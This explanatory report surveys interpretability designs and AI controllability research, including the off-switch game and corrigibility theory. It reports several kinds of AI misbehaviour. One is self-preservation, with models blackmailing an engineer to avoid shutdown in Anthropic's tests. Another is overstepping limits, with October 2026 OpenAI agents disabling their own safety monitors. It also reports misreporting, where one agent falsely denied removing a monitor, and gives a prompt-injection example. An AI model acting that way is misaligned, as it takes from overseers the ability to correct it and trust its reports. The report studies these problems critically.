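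To find out how a model does a particular task, the researchers isolated a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. A pruning algorithm attached an on-off switch to every node (a neuron or a single channel that carries information between layers) and adjusted the switches to reduce both the model's errors and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that are switched off stay at their average value, so they carry no information about the current input.

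Pruning stopped at a loss of 0.15, which means the model typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86). The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models (which have no such limit on their weights) that predicted code equally well. When the researchers ran the test in reverse, switching off only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

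The simplest circuit closes a string of text in Python. If the string opened with a double quotation mark, it must close with one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges (the nonzero weights between nodes), and it works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening mark. A "quote detector" is positive for either kind of mark. A "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
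2. In a later layer, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, searches the earlier tokens. It compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier token. The quote detector supplies the key, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies a value from the token it attends to. The type classifier supplies this value, and its sign determines which closing mark the model writes.

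Suppose the opening mark has a match score of 5 and nine other tokens have a score of 0. (These numbers are invented.) The head then gives the mark this share of its attention:

attention = e^5 / (e^5 + 9 × e^0) = 148.4 / 157.4 ≈ 0.94

If the classifier is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for everything else, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94.

Understanding another circuit let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake the model would make. This circuit determines whether to close one list or two, which depends on how deeply the lists are nested. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a nested list. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens average 0.10, but two in 100 tokens average 0.02, which is less than the average for one bracket in 20 (0.05). Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat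 a long nested list as flat. It did, even when they ran the whole model instead of the circuit, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite error.

The three circuits studied closely are among the easiest cases. The researchers chose them because they looked simple, and studying each one took about a day of a researcher's time. Circuits for more complex tasks still spread some concepts across several nodes. Even in the quotation mark circuit, only some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data.

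A circuit can also be easy to understand without being faithful to how the full model works. Freezing the rest of the model at its average shows that the circuit can do the task, but the full model might normally do it another way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test is imperfect, and Jacob Drori raised this concern in a 2026 post, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

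### What a single weight does

Circuits explain only the tasks that researchers choose to study. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) instead examines whether a short description can capture, across all of the model's inputs, when a single weight matters.

Researchers set one weight to zero and found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 descriptions of those places, each written as a short program. For one weight, the best description was that the current word is "import" or "from".

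To score a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description applied. The share of the weight's effect that came back is the recovery. They also restored it only where the description did not apply, which gives the inverse. A good description has a high recovery and a low inverse:

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

A recovery of 0.9 and an inverse of 0.2 give a score of 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. The description also may not apply to more than half of the text. In the strictest version of the test, it had to keep working on ten fresh samples. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

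| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Sparse training made reliable descriptions of weights about six times as common, but more than 90% of the sparse story model's nonzero weights still lacked one. Weights with a large effect were more likely to have a reliable description, and roughly a quarter of them did in the sparse models.

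The test may undercount the weights people can understand, because nearly all the descriptions were based only on a word or its immediate neighbours. A weight that responds to the subject of a paragraph would probably fail. Even a weight that passes is only partly understood, since the description covers when it matters but not what it does then.

### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. This legibility tax is very large compared with the lost accuracy in the prover-verifier experiments. Part of it comes from the hardware, because AI chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else.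 They have ideas for better software, but argue that even specially designed hardware could not close the gap.

When the researchers made a network wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to interpret. But they have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and leading models are vastly larger. Training on more data didn't solve this problem, because it made the models better at predicting code but generally made their circuits larger.

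Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They hope to build one at the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and look in it for patterns that might recur in larger models. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's activations for quote type and translated the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. If the method improves, developers could use it to study a narrow but important behaviour of a large model, such as deception.

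### Passing predictions through labelled concepts

Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, chose a much lighter constraint. Its model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and does most of its computation in an ordinary dense network. A concept layer between that network and the output rewrites the network's final activations as a sum of concepts.

To build a list of concepts, the company first had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. Software then grouped the tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. Another model used this list to label the training text.

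Nine people looked at words associated with 100 sampled concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and rated them incoherent in 17%. In a second test on 34 concepts, raters scored how well labels fit, giving the library's labels an average of 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50. This is evidence that the labels are sensible, but it doesn't establish whether the trained model uses each concept as its label suggests.

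At each position, the concept layer splits the network's activations h into three parts:

h = Σ k_i K_i + Σ u_j U_j + ε

Here k_i is how active labelled concept i is, from 0 to 1, and K_i is the direction that represents it. The terms u_j and U_j do the same for concepts that the model learned without labels. The remainder, ε, is whatever is left over. To score a possible next word y, the model multiplies h by a set of output weights W_y. Because this step involves only multiplication and addition, the score splits in the same way:

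score of y = Σ k_i (K_i · W_y) + Σ u_j (U_j · W_y) + ε · W_y

Suppose the word is "court", with these invented contributions:

| Part | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Law (labelled) | 2.7 |
| Tennis (labelled) | 0.4 |
| All unlabelled concepts | 1.8 |
| Remainder | 0.6 |
| Total | 5.5 |

A reader can see that the model mostly used the legal sense of "court", and that removing the law term here would lower the score to 2.8.

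The split is always exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. It would be exact even with 33,732 meaningless directions and an enormous remainder, so the explanation is useful only if the remainder is small and the labels are accurate. Guide Labs trains for both by training the layer to detect labelled concepts, training the unlabelled concepts to fill in what the labelled ones miss, discouraging overlap between the two, and randomly dropping the remainder so that the model can't rely on it.

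### How much of a prediction has a name?

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a prediction that passes through concepts, ignoring whether each part raises or lowers the score:

concept contribution = (labelled + unlabelled) / (labelled + unlabelled + remainder)

In the example above, this is (3.1 + 1.8) / 5.5, or 0.89. Steerling-8B scored 0.876 after its main training and 0.893 after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. However, a high score does not mean that people can read most of the prediction, because the measure counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together. If the labelled concepts in the example had contributed only 0.1 and the unlabelled ones 4.8, the result would still be 0.89.

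The unlabelled part could be large. Steerling-8B has 101,196 unlabelled concepts, three for every labelled one, and after the later stages of training each prediction can draw on up to 128 unlabelled concepts but only 32 labelled ones. When the researchers removed the remainder from a smaller model, the concept contribution automatically rose to 1, but accuracy on a test of everyday situations fell from about 36% to 31%, so they kept the remainder.

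Even if every concept had a label, the concept layer would explain only the last step. A user could learn that "law" added 2.7 to the score, but not why the 32 layers before it made "law" active. A label may also be incomplete, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. They claim only that the model can be used to answer certain questions about an output, not that the whole model is understandable.

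With Steerling-8B, researchers can also estimate which words in a prompt mattered by comparing the model's score with and without each word. The model can handle missing words because it was trained to restore hidden ones. A search tool finds training passages similar to an output, but the researchers acknowledge that similarity doesn't prove a passage influenced the model.

### Steering by concept

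If a model represents a concept as a direction, people can try to control the model by adding more of that direction to its activations:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept direction

A positive strength pushes the model towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away. Researchers can steer ordinary models this way too, but they first have to estimate the concept's direction from examples, whereas in Steerling-8B it is already one of the model's parameters. The aim is similar to that in Weld and Bansal's pneumonia example, where an expert could fix a model by setting one wrong term to zero.

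In practice, steering was unreliable at first. It often failed on less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The model had never met an artificially added concept during training. Guide Labs therefore added short training phases that inserted a concept and rewarded the model for activating and expressing it. An AI judge scored text for 72 concepts, giving 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and 0 to 2 for the quality of the writing:

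| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention, earlier model | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Description of the concept in the prompt, earlier model | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, earlier model | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the new training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean, so it is low if either part is low. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did but produced worse text. Overall, the improved version only matched a prompt given to the earlier model. Steering may still be useful when a developer doesn't want to depend on the model following written instructions, but at this level of reliability it is a poor substitute for a safety control.

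### Does the concept layer make a model weaker?

Guide Labs trained models of several sizes with and without a concept layer, and concluded that the layer adds a small overhead that stays fixed as models grow. This is partly arithmetic, because a layer with a fixed list of concepts grows more slowly than the rest of the network. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model whose main network has 10 million, but about 4% in Steerling-8B, and would make up less than 1% in a leading model. Its share would fall less if the company reached its goal of millions of concepts.

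The measures of interpretability also improved with scale. Larger training runs produced models that detected labelled concepts more accurately, kept labelled and unlabelled concepts further apart, and passed more of each prediction through concepts. The words each concept promoted also matched its label better.

The evidence for a fixed performance penalty is promising but weaker than the headline suggests. Among the smaller models with concept layers, the largest training budget was only about 31 times the smallest, and Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times that largest budget. A curve fitted to the smaller models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72 (lower is better), so the larger model did not do much worse than expected. But Guide Labs did not measure the penalty directly by training an 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer on the same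 data.

Instead, the company compared Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size. These are the average scores, in percent, before and after instruction tuning. The two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
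| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B performed within about 10% of the average of its peers, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After tuning, it was about 26% below their average. These peers are all well behind the models of late 2026.

The concept layer may account for little of either gap. Steerling-8B had less training, its data contained little mathematics or code at first, and an early choice to hide too many words damaged its general knowledge until later training repaired it. For the same reasons, the comparison can't establish that the layer has little downside. Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it offers Steerling-8B through a product called Clarity.

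### Why the two costs are so different

Gao and colleagues found that an interpretable model needs hundreds of times more resources than an ordinary one, while Madsen and colleagues found that it needs only slightly more. Both findings can be right because their designs constrain very different amounts of the model's computation.

| | Weight-sparse transformer | Concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| What the design constrains | Nearly every connection | The last step before the output |
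| What people can follow | A circuit from input to output, for simple tasks | The concepts that raised or lowered a word's score |
| What remains unclear | Most complex behaviour | Earlier layers, unlabelled concepts and the remainder |
| Reported cost | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | A small offset that does not grow |

A concept layer reduces accuracy only slightly, largely because the network can still use information that does not fit the labelled concepts. That information can pass through an unlabelled concept or the remainder, and the earlier layers can compute in any way. A sparse network has no such routes, because a connection with a weight of zero carries no information. Accuracy fell when Guide Labs removed the remainder, which suggests that a concept layer would reduce accuracy more if developers closed off these routes.

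The projects also use "interpretable" in different senses. Gao and colleagues count the connections in a circuit, while Madsen and colleagues check concepts against labels. Longer training can therefore have opposite effects on the two measures: it improved the match between concepts and labels at Guide Labs but enlarged the circuits at OpenAI. Both projects found that a bigger network can be easier to interpret than a smaller one of the same design. However, a sparse model can improve with size in this way and still need hundreds of times the computing power of a comparable dense one.

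### Building a system from human-like steps

Another option is to leave the networks as they are and make the system around them easy to follow. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour proposed this in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), when they led Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. They wanted AI systems to imitate human reasoning, though not the brain, by solving problems in steps like those a person would take. They also wanted designers to be able to predict and limit the systems' abilities. Designers could still use opaque components such as language models, but would use as few as possible and keep track of where they were.

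A system that reviews contracts could be built from three components. The first finds the clauses about ending the contract, the second compares each clause with a checklist, and the third writes a question about every mismatch. A lawyer can check the result of each step, replace a faulty component or stop the process halfway. If a single model reads the contract and gives a verdict, the lawyer can check only the verdict and whatever explanation comes with it.

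One objection is that systems that work through explicit steps would be slower to build and probably less capable. Someone has to work out the steps for every kind of task, while developers can improve an ordinary model on thousands of tasks at once by training it further. Some abilities also have no obvious steps. People recognise a friend's face without being able to explain how, so a system that had to do the same would still need an opaque component for the hardest part.

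The proposal, which its full title calls "naive", was also underspecified. It gave no test for whether a step is human-like and no way to confirm that a component does only its assigned job. A powerful language model could do more than its step requires. For example, the clause-finding component might also evaluate the contract and leave out clauses that count against its conclusion, and every later step would still look reasonable. Yu and colleagues found a related problem in written reasoning, where a model's answer was often settled before it wrote the steps that appeared to lead to it.

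In December 2024, Conjecture published a roadmap that developed the idea into "cognitive software", which developers would build from understandable parts, as they do other programs. Neither publication compared a working system with an ordinary model, so it is still unknown what developers would give up by using the approach. Today's AI agents outwardly resemble this design in some ways, since they divide tasks into steps, use tools and keep logs. But a large opaque model usually chooses the steps, which Leahy and Alfour wanted to avoid.

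### Concepts that people do not have

All three designs assume that human concepts are a good fit for what the system does. John Wentworth's essay *Alignment as Translation* (2020) gives a reason to doubt this. People describe what they want in terms such as "tree" or "healthy", but a capable system may model the world in other terms, some of which may have no human counterpart. A system that could track every molecule in a forest could predict what happens there without the concept of a tree. Asking it to protect the trees would require translating "tree" into its terms, and an error in the translation could go unnoticed.

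The bracket circuit is a small example of such an error. Gao and colleagues label one of its channels "nesting depth", and the label fits short lists. But the channel holds an average over the text, which falls as a list gets longer even though the true depth stays the same. Programmers wouldn't normally count brackets this way, and anyone who relied on the label would have been wrong about long lists.

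The same example also weakens the argument. Nobody had a name for the model's concept, but one sentence explains it, and that explanation correctly predicted a new mistake. People can sometimes learn a concept that has no human counterpart. Mathematicians are learning such concepts on a much larger scale from the machine-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Some overlap between a model's concepts and human ones is also to be expected, because language models learn mostly from human writing, which is organised around human concepts. Wentworth himself later proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, that very different minds tend to arrive at many of the same concepts because of how the world is structured. Guide Labs' results are consistent with this, since concepts matched their labels better as training increased, with an average score of 3.8 out of 5 in Steerling-8B.

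However, that result is weak evidence about unfamiliar concepts, because the company chose the labels in advance, trained the model to detect them, and then checked whether they fitted. Any concept that people lack would be among the unlabelled concepts, in the remainder, or in the earlier layers, which this test does not cover. Steerling-8B is also far less capable than the systems that Wentworth had in mind, and studying a model that mostly imitates human text may reveal little about one that makes its own discoveries.

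The harder problem may be the number of concepts and how they combine. If a system used a million concepts and each took an hour to learn, nobody could learn them all, even though a person could understand any one of them. Gao and colleagues suggest using AI models to help interpret large circuits, but people would then have to trust those models. Gao and colleagues also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

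For now, the best test of a translation is whether it predicts something new, as it did with the long lists. This test can work even for a concept that has no name. But someone has to think of a case where the label and the model's real concept would lead to different results, which gets harder as the concepts become less familiar.

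## Can models be trained to accept correction and stay within instructions?

Developers can train a model to accept correction and stay within its instructions more often, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it always will. This training works directly on behaviour, unlike designs that make a model's internals readable, so developers can use it without understanding the model's concepts. But a model that behaves well in every situation its developers thought to train and test may still behave badly in one they didn't anticipate.

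Controllability covers too much to train or test as a single skill. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder. At least four behaviours matter:

- The agent should follow the instruction as the user meant it. It can delete duplicate drafts but should keep the signed contracts, even though nobody mentioned them.
- It should ask when the instruction is unclear, for instance if two different budgets both have "final" in their names.
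- It should stop when told to, without finishing the last few files first.
- It should leave oversight in place. The backup and the activity log may slow the job down, but a request to tidy up is not permission to turn them off.

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. If it asked about every file, it would never delete a contract, but it wouldn't save anyone any time.

Theorists have paid particular attention to whether agents will let people shut them down. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the aim as an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's theorems suggest that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when doing so interferes with their other goals.

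### The off-switch game

Nobody can write down everything that makes a job well done. Paul Christiano's *The Steering Problem* (2018) gives the example of an AI system that runs an academic conference. It may be impossible to describe a good conference fully, and a system that maximised scores on a short feedback form would design the conference to score well. A system that treats an incomplete objective as final also has a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't achieve the objective once it is shut down.

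*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes making the system uncertain about its objective. In the game, a robot aims to benefit a person but has only an estimate of how much a planned action would help or harm them. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off, which has a value of 0.

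Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the person knows which it is:

acting at once = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

waiting = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting at once because the person's veto removes the expected harm (0.2 × 20). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot's estimate gives both benefit and harm some probability. But the advantage can be small. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9.

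The result is attractive because nobody has to program a separate obedience rule. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone because the person's decision gives it information about its own objective.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

People make mistakes, so let the person make the wrong choice with probability ε, either blocking a good action or allowing a harmful one. Write G for the expected gain from the good outcome (8 in the first example) and L for the expected loss from the bad one (4):

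acting at once = G − L

waiting = G × (1 − ε) − L × ε

Waiting is better than acting when ε is below L / (G + L). In the first example the limit is 4/12, so the robot should consult anyone who errs less than a third of the time. When the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, the limit falls to 0.2/10.1, or about 2%. If the robot is certain, L is zero, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting.

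Sometimes a robot is right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot could wrongly treat a competent adult the same way.

They also derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate follows a normal distribution:

incentive to wait = σ² × S − |μ| × C

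Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the estimate. S is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value. C is the probability that the person overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. If the person presses the switch at random, S is zero and the robot learns nothing about the action's value from the press.

Making a robot's uncertainty, σ², as large as possible would make it less useful, although the formula seems to support doing so. In the researchers' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually reduced that value, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

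### Objections to the game

Even rare human errors can remove an AI system's incentive to ask before acting. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant deciding whether to book its user an expensive hotel. The assistant considers every value of the hotel to her between −10 and 90 equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, while asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if she always answers accurately. If she gives a misleading answer more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Neth considers misleading answers common, since people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves.

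One reply is that an assistant shouldn't defer to an answer that is probably mistaken. Neth agrees that this can be reasonable if the assistant's initial beliefs are sound. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. If people can err, designers have to get the assistant's initial beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Another reply is that failures to defer might be extremely rare. Neth answers that a single failure could do irreversible damage, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect failures to be rare.

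Designers can also make mistakes that the person operating the off switch cannot correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a system has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it count a serious harm as a benefit. A faulty system has no incentive to obey a shutdown command, because the command doesn't reveal the error. A hard-coded stop, which takes effect whatever the system has calculated, solves the problem in this example, but it fails if the system can avoid situations where the stop works. Carey also considers compensating the system so that it loses nothing by shutting down, but even a slight benefit from avoiding the switch can defeat this.

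Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, about what happens once a system has learned everything it can about people's preferences. Yudkowsky argues that a system with a flawed method for inferring preferences can do better than accept shutdown by continuing to run, gathering the remaining evidence, and then pursuing whatever it has inferred. It would stop deferring once further evidence was no longer worth collecting, and it could foresee that point and protect itself in advance.

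Russell replied that a system could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. He added that a system whose final objective was 0.1% off would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves unaided. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence can correct. Carey's sign error is a simple example of this, so Russell's defence depends on designers being able to exclude such errors.

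Even a rational person and a correctly designed assistant may do better if the assistant doesn't always wait, because each may know something the other does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

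| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0. The average value is then (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits for permission only with the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

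If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring to the person becomes optimal again. Making an assistant easier to understand can therefore make it easier to control, because a well-informed person is worth deferring to. Partial improvements are less dependable, since Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less.

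*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of situations, no single reward can satisfy all five criteria for accepting correction that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. It instead gives the agent several objectives in strict order, so that the task counts only after the safety objectives have ruled out forbidden actions. Designers no longer have to derive obedience from a correct estimate of human preferences, but they still have to specify the safety objectives and get a trained model to follow them.

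### Ranked instructions and written values

The off-switch game assumes a system that keeps explicit probabilities about what people want. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the usual way of training modern AI has no obvious place for these probabilities. Developers therefore more directly train models to defer.

One method is to train models to rank instructions by their source. Typically, the developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then any text the model comes across while working. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one email contains an order to forward every message to a stranger. The agent should treat the order as part of the email and not obey it. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. OpenAI trains models to put trusted instructions first through a project called IH-Challenge, and reports that this makes them more resistant to prompt injection.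 A ranking helps when two instructions conflict, but it doesn't settle what a single instruction covers.

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. The constitution describes the model's values, character and ethical framework in about 20,000 words. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses it both in training on chosen examples and in reinforcement learning.

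Models can also lose track of an instruction during a long task. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model for long tasks after several incidents. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour aligned for longer. Correction during a task depends on this memory. If a user tells an agent in the first hour to leave the contracts alone, the agent must still follow that instruction in the tenth hour. OpenAI also built tests from real incidents and found that improving a model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use.

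### Teaching a model the reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes took drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the blackmail exercise was designed to produce results that would make the risk real to policymakers.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of this misbehavior and tried to correct it. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers concluded that, in the unfamiliar role of an agent, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

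In most of their experiments, they further trained older Claude models, which had been pretrained before the scenarios were published. The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged its misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Amounts of training text are in tokens.

| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
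| Similar dilemmas, keeping responses that avoided the bad act | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better explanations of the model's values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers got the better explanations by giving the model extra instructions. They had the best results when they told it to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instructions before training, so the model learned to respond that way without them.

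In the advice data, unlike in the tests, the user faced the dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the model only gave advice. Claude then rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, so the subject of the conversations can't explain the improvement, and the quality of the answers mattered much more.

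Training on the dilemmas themselves made the tests less informative. It lowered the scores on those tests but did not improve results as much on a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

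In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Similar improvements persisted when the researchers trained a smaller model further with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. They did not test whether the improvements would survive training that rewards cheating, and they say their methods cannot replace well-designed rewards.

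The results are good evidence that some training carries over to new situations, but not all of it does, since training on similar dilemmas had only a narrow effect. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

These tests cover only part of controllability. They measure whether a model will do something terrible to protect itself or its goal, but not whether an agent stops when a user interrupts it, or whether it applies a correction halfway through a job. In one example, the trained model considers five responses to its planned shutdown and chooses to comply, partly because the company's leaders had approved the decision through a proper process. The reasoning is good, but it makes compliance depend on the model's own judgement of what is proper. Neth found a similar weakness in the off-switch game, where deference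 depends on the system's initial beliefs.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show how an agent can go beyond a routine instruction. Both happened during internal coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system when it turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts.

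OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra was moving a program to a new setup and removed its monitoring to match a reference version. It then told the user it had not removed the monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

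Few people would think an instruction not to send messages covered security alerts when the person who gave it was talking about a search, though the literal wording could include them. The agents had evidently identified a question about permission, so this was also a good time to ask. In terms of the off-switch game, asking would have taken little effort, and the person could easily have given an informed answer.

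OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents went too far in trying to finish their tasks. It had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring and said it had no satisfying explanation. A misread instruction could explain why the agents weakened the monitoring, but not the false denial. The company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off.

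GPT-6 Astra was involved even though OpenAI had reported that it was significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Nobody was attempting a jailbreak in the October case. Evidently, a model that resists hostile users may not leave oversight in place during ordinary work.

OpenAI is developing tests for whether models tend to evade monitoring and is trying to make monitoring harder for them to disable. Like Carey's hard-coded stop, monitoring that is harder to disable can help whether the agents misunderstood their instructions or were avoiding oversight, but an agent may find a way around either one.

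## Can legible systems be obtained by selection?

Selection can produce more legible systems, but only if some of the candidates are legible and the people choosing among them measure legibility. But developers choose models mainly for their abilities, and in recent experiments users preferred systems that agreed with them.

Training changes a model, while selection only decides which candidates to keep. A developer who can't reliably train a behaviour into a model can still refuse to release models that lack it.

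Buyers also select when they choose among developers' products. Over many rounds, the two kinds of selection combine, because developers build on designs that sold well and train new models on users' ratings. Domestication is a natural comparison, because people have also changed animals through many rounds of selection.

### Many models that fit equally well

The best argument for selection comes from statistics. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, one model might predict heart disease from age and blood pressure, and another from weight and cholesterol, with about the same number of errors.

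Breiman also thought that accurate models generally had to be complicated. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's own discovery counts against this view. If many models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple enough to understand, and a developer can choose one of those without losing accuracy.

The formal version, from Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model that does nearly as well as the best one:

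error of the model ≤ lowest error + small margin

Suppose the best model of some risk is a complicated curve that never differs from a straight line by more than one percentage point. If changing the predictions by up to one point keeps the error within the margin, the straight line is in the set too. The larger the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model whose predictions are close to those of a complicated one.

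Noise in the data tends to enlarge the set. When outcomes are partly random, a complicated model fits accidents in its training data and then does worse on new cases, so it loses its advantage over simpler models.

Rudin's evidence includes work by Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley found that models using from 27 to 36 characteristics of a borrower performed equally well on test data. A readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Similarly, when Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than a simple statistical model. The simple model also let power engineers comment on it and help correct the data.

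Breiman dismissed Hoadley's result as an exception. Rudin thinks Breiman compared complicated models with the wrong simple ones, namely linear models and decision trees built by a shortcut that often missed the best tree. Modern computers can find much better small trees and, for some datasets, list every good one.

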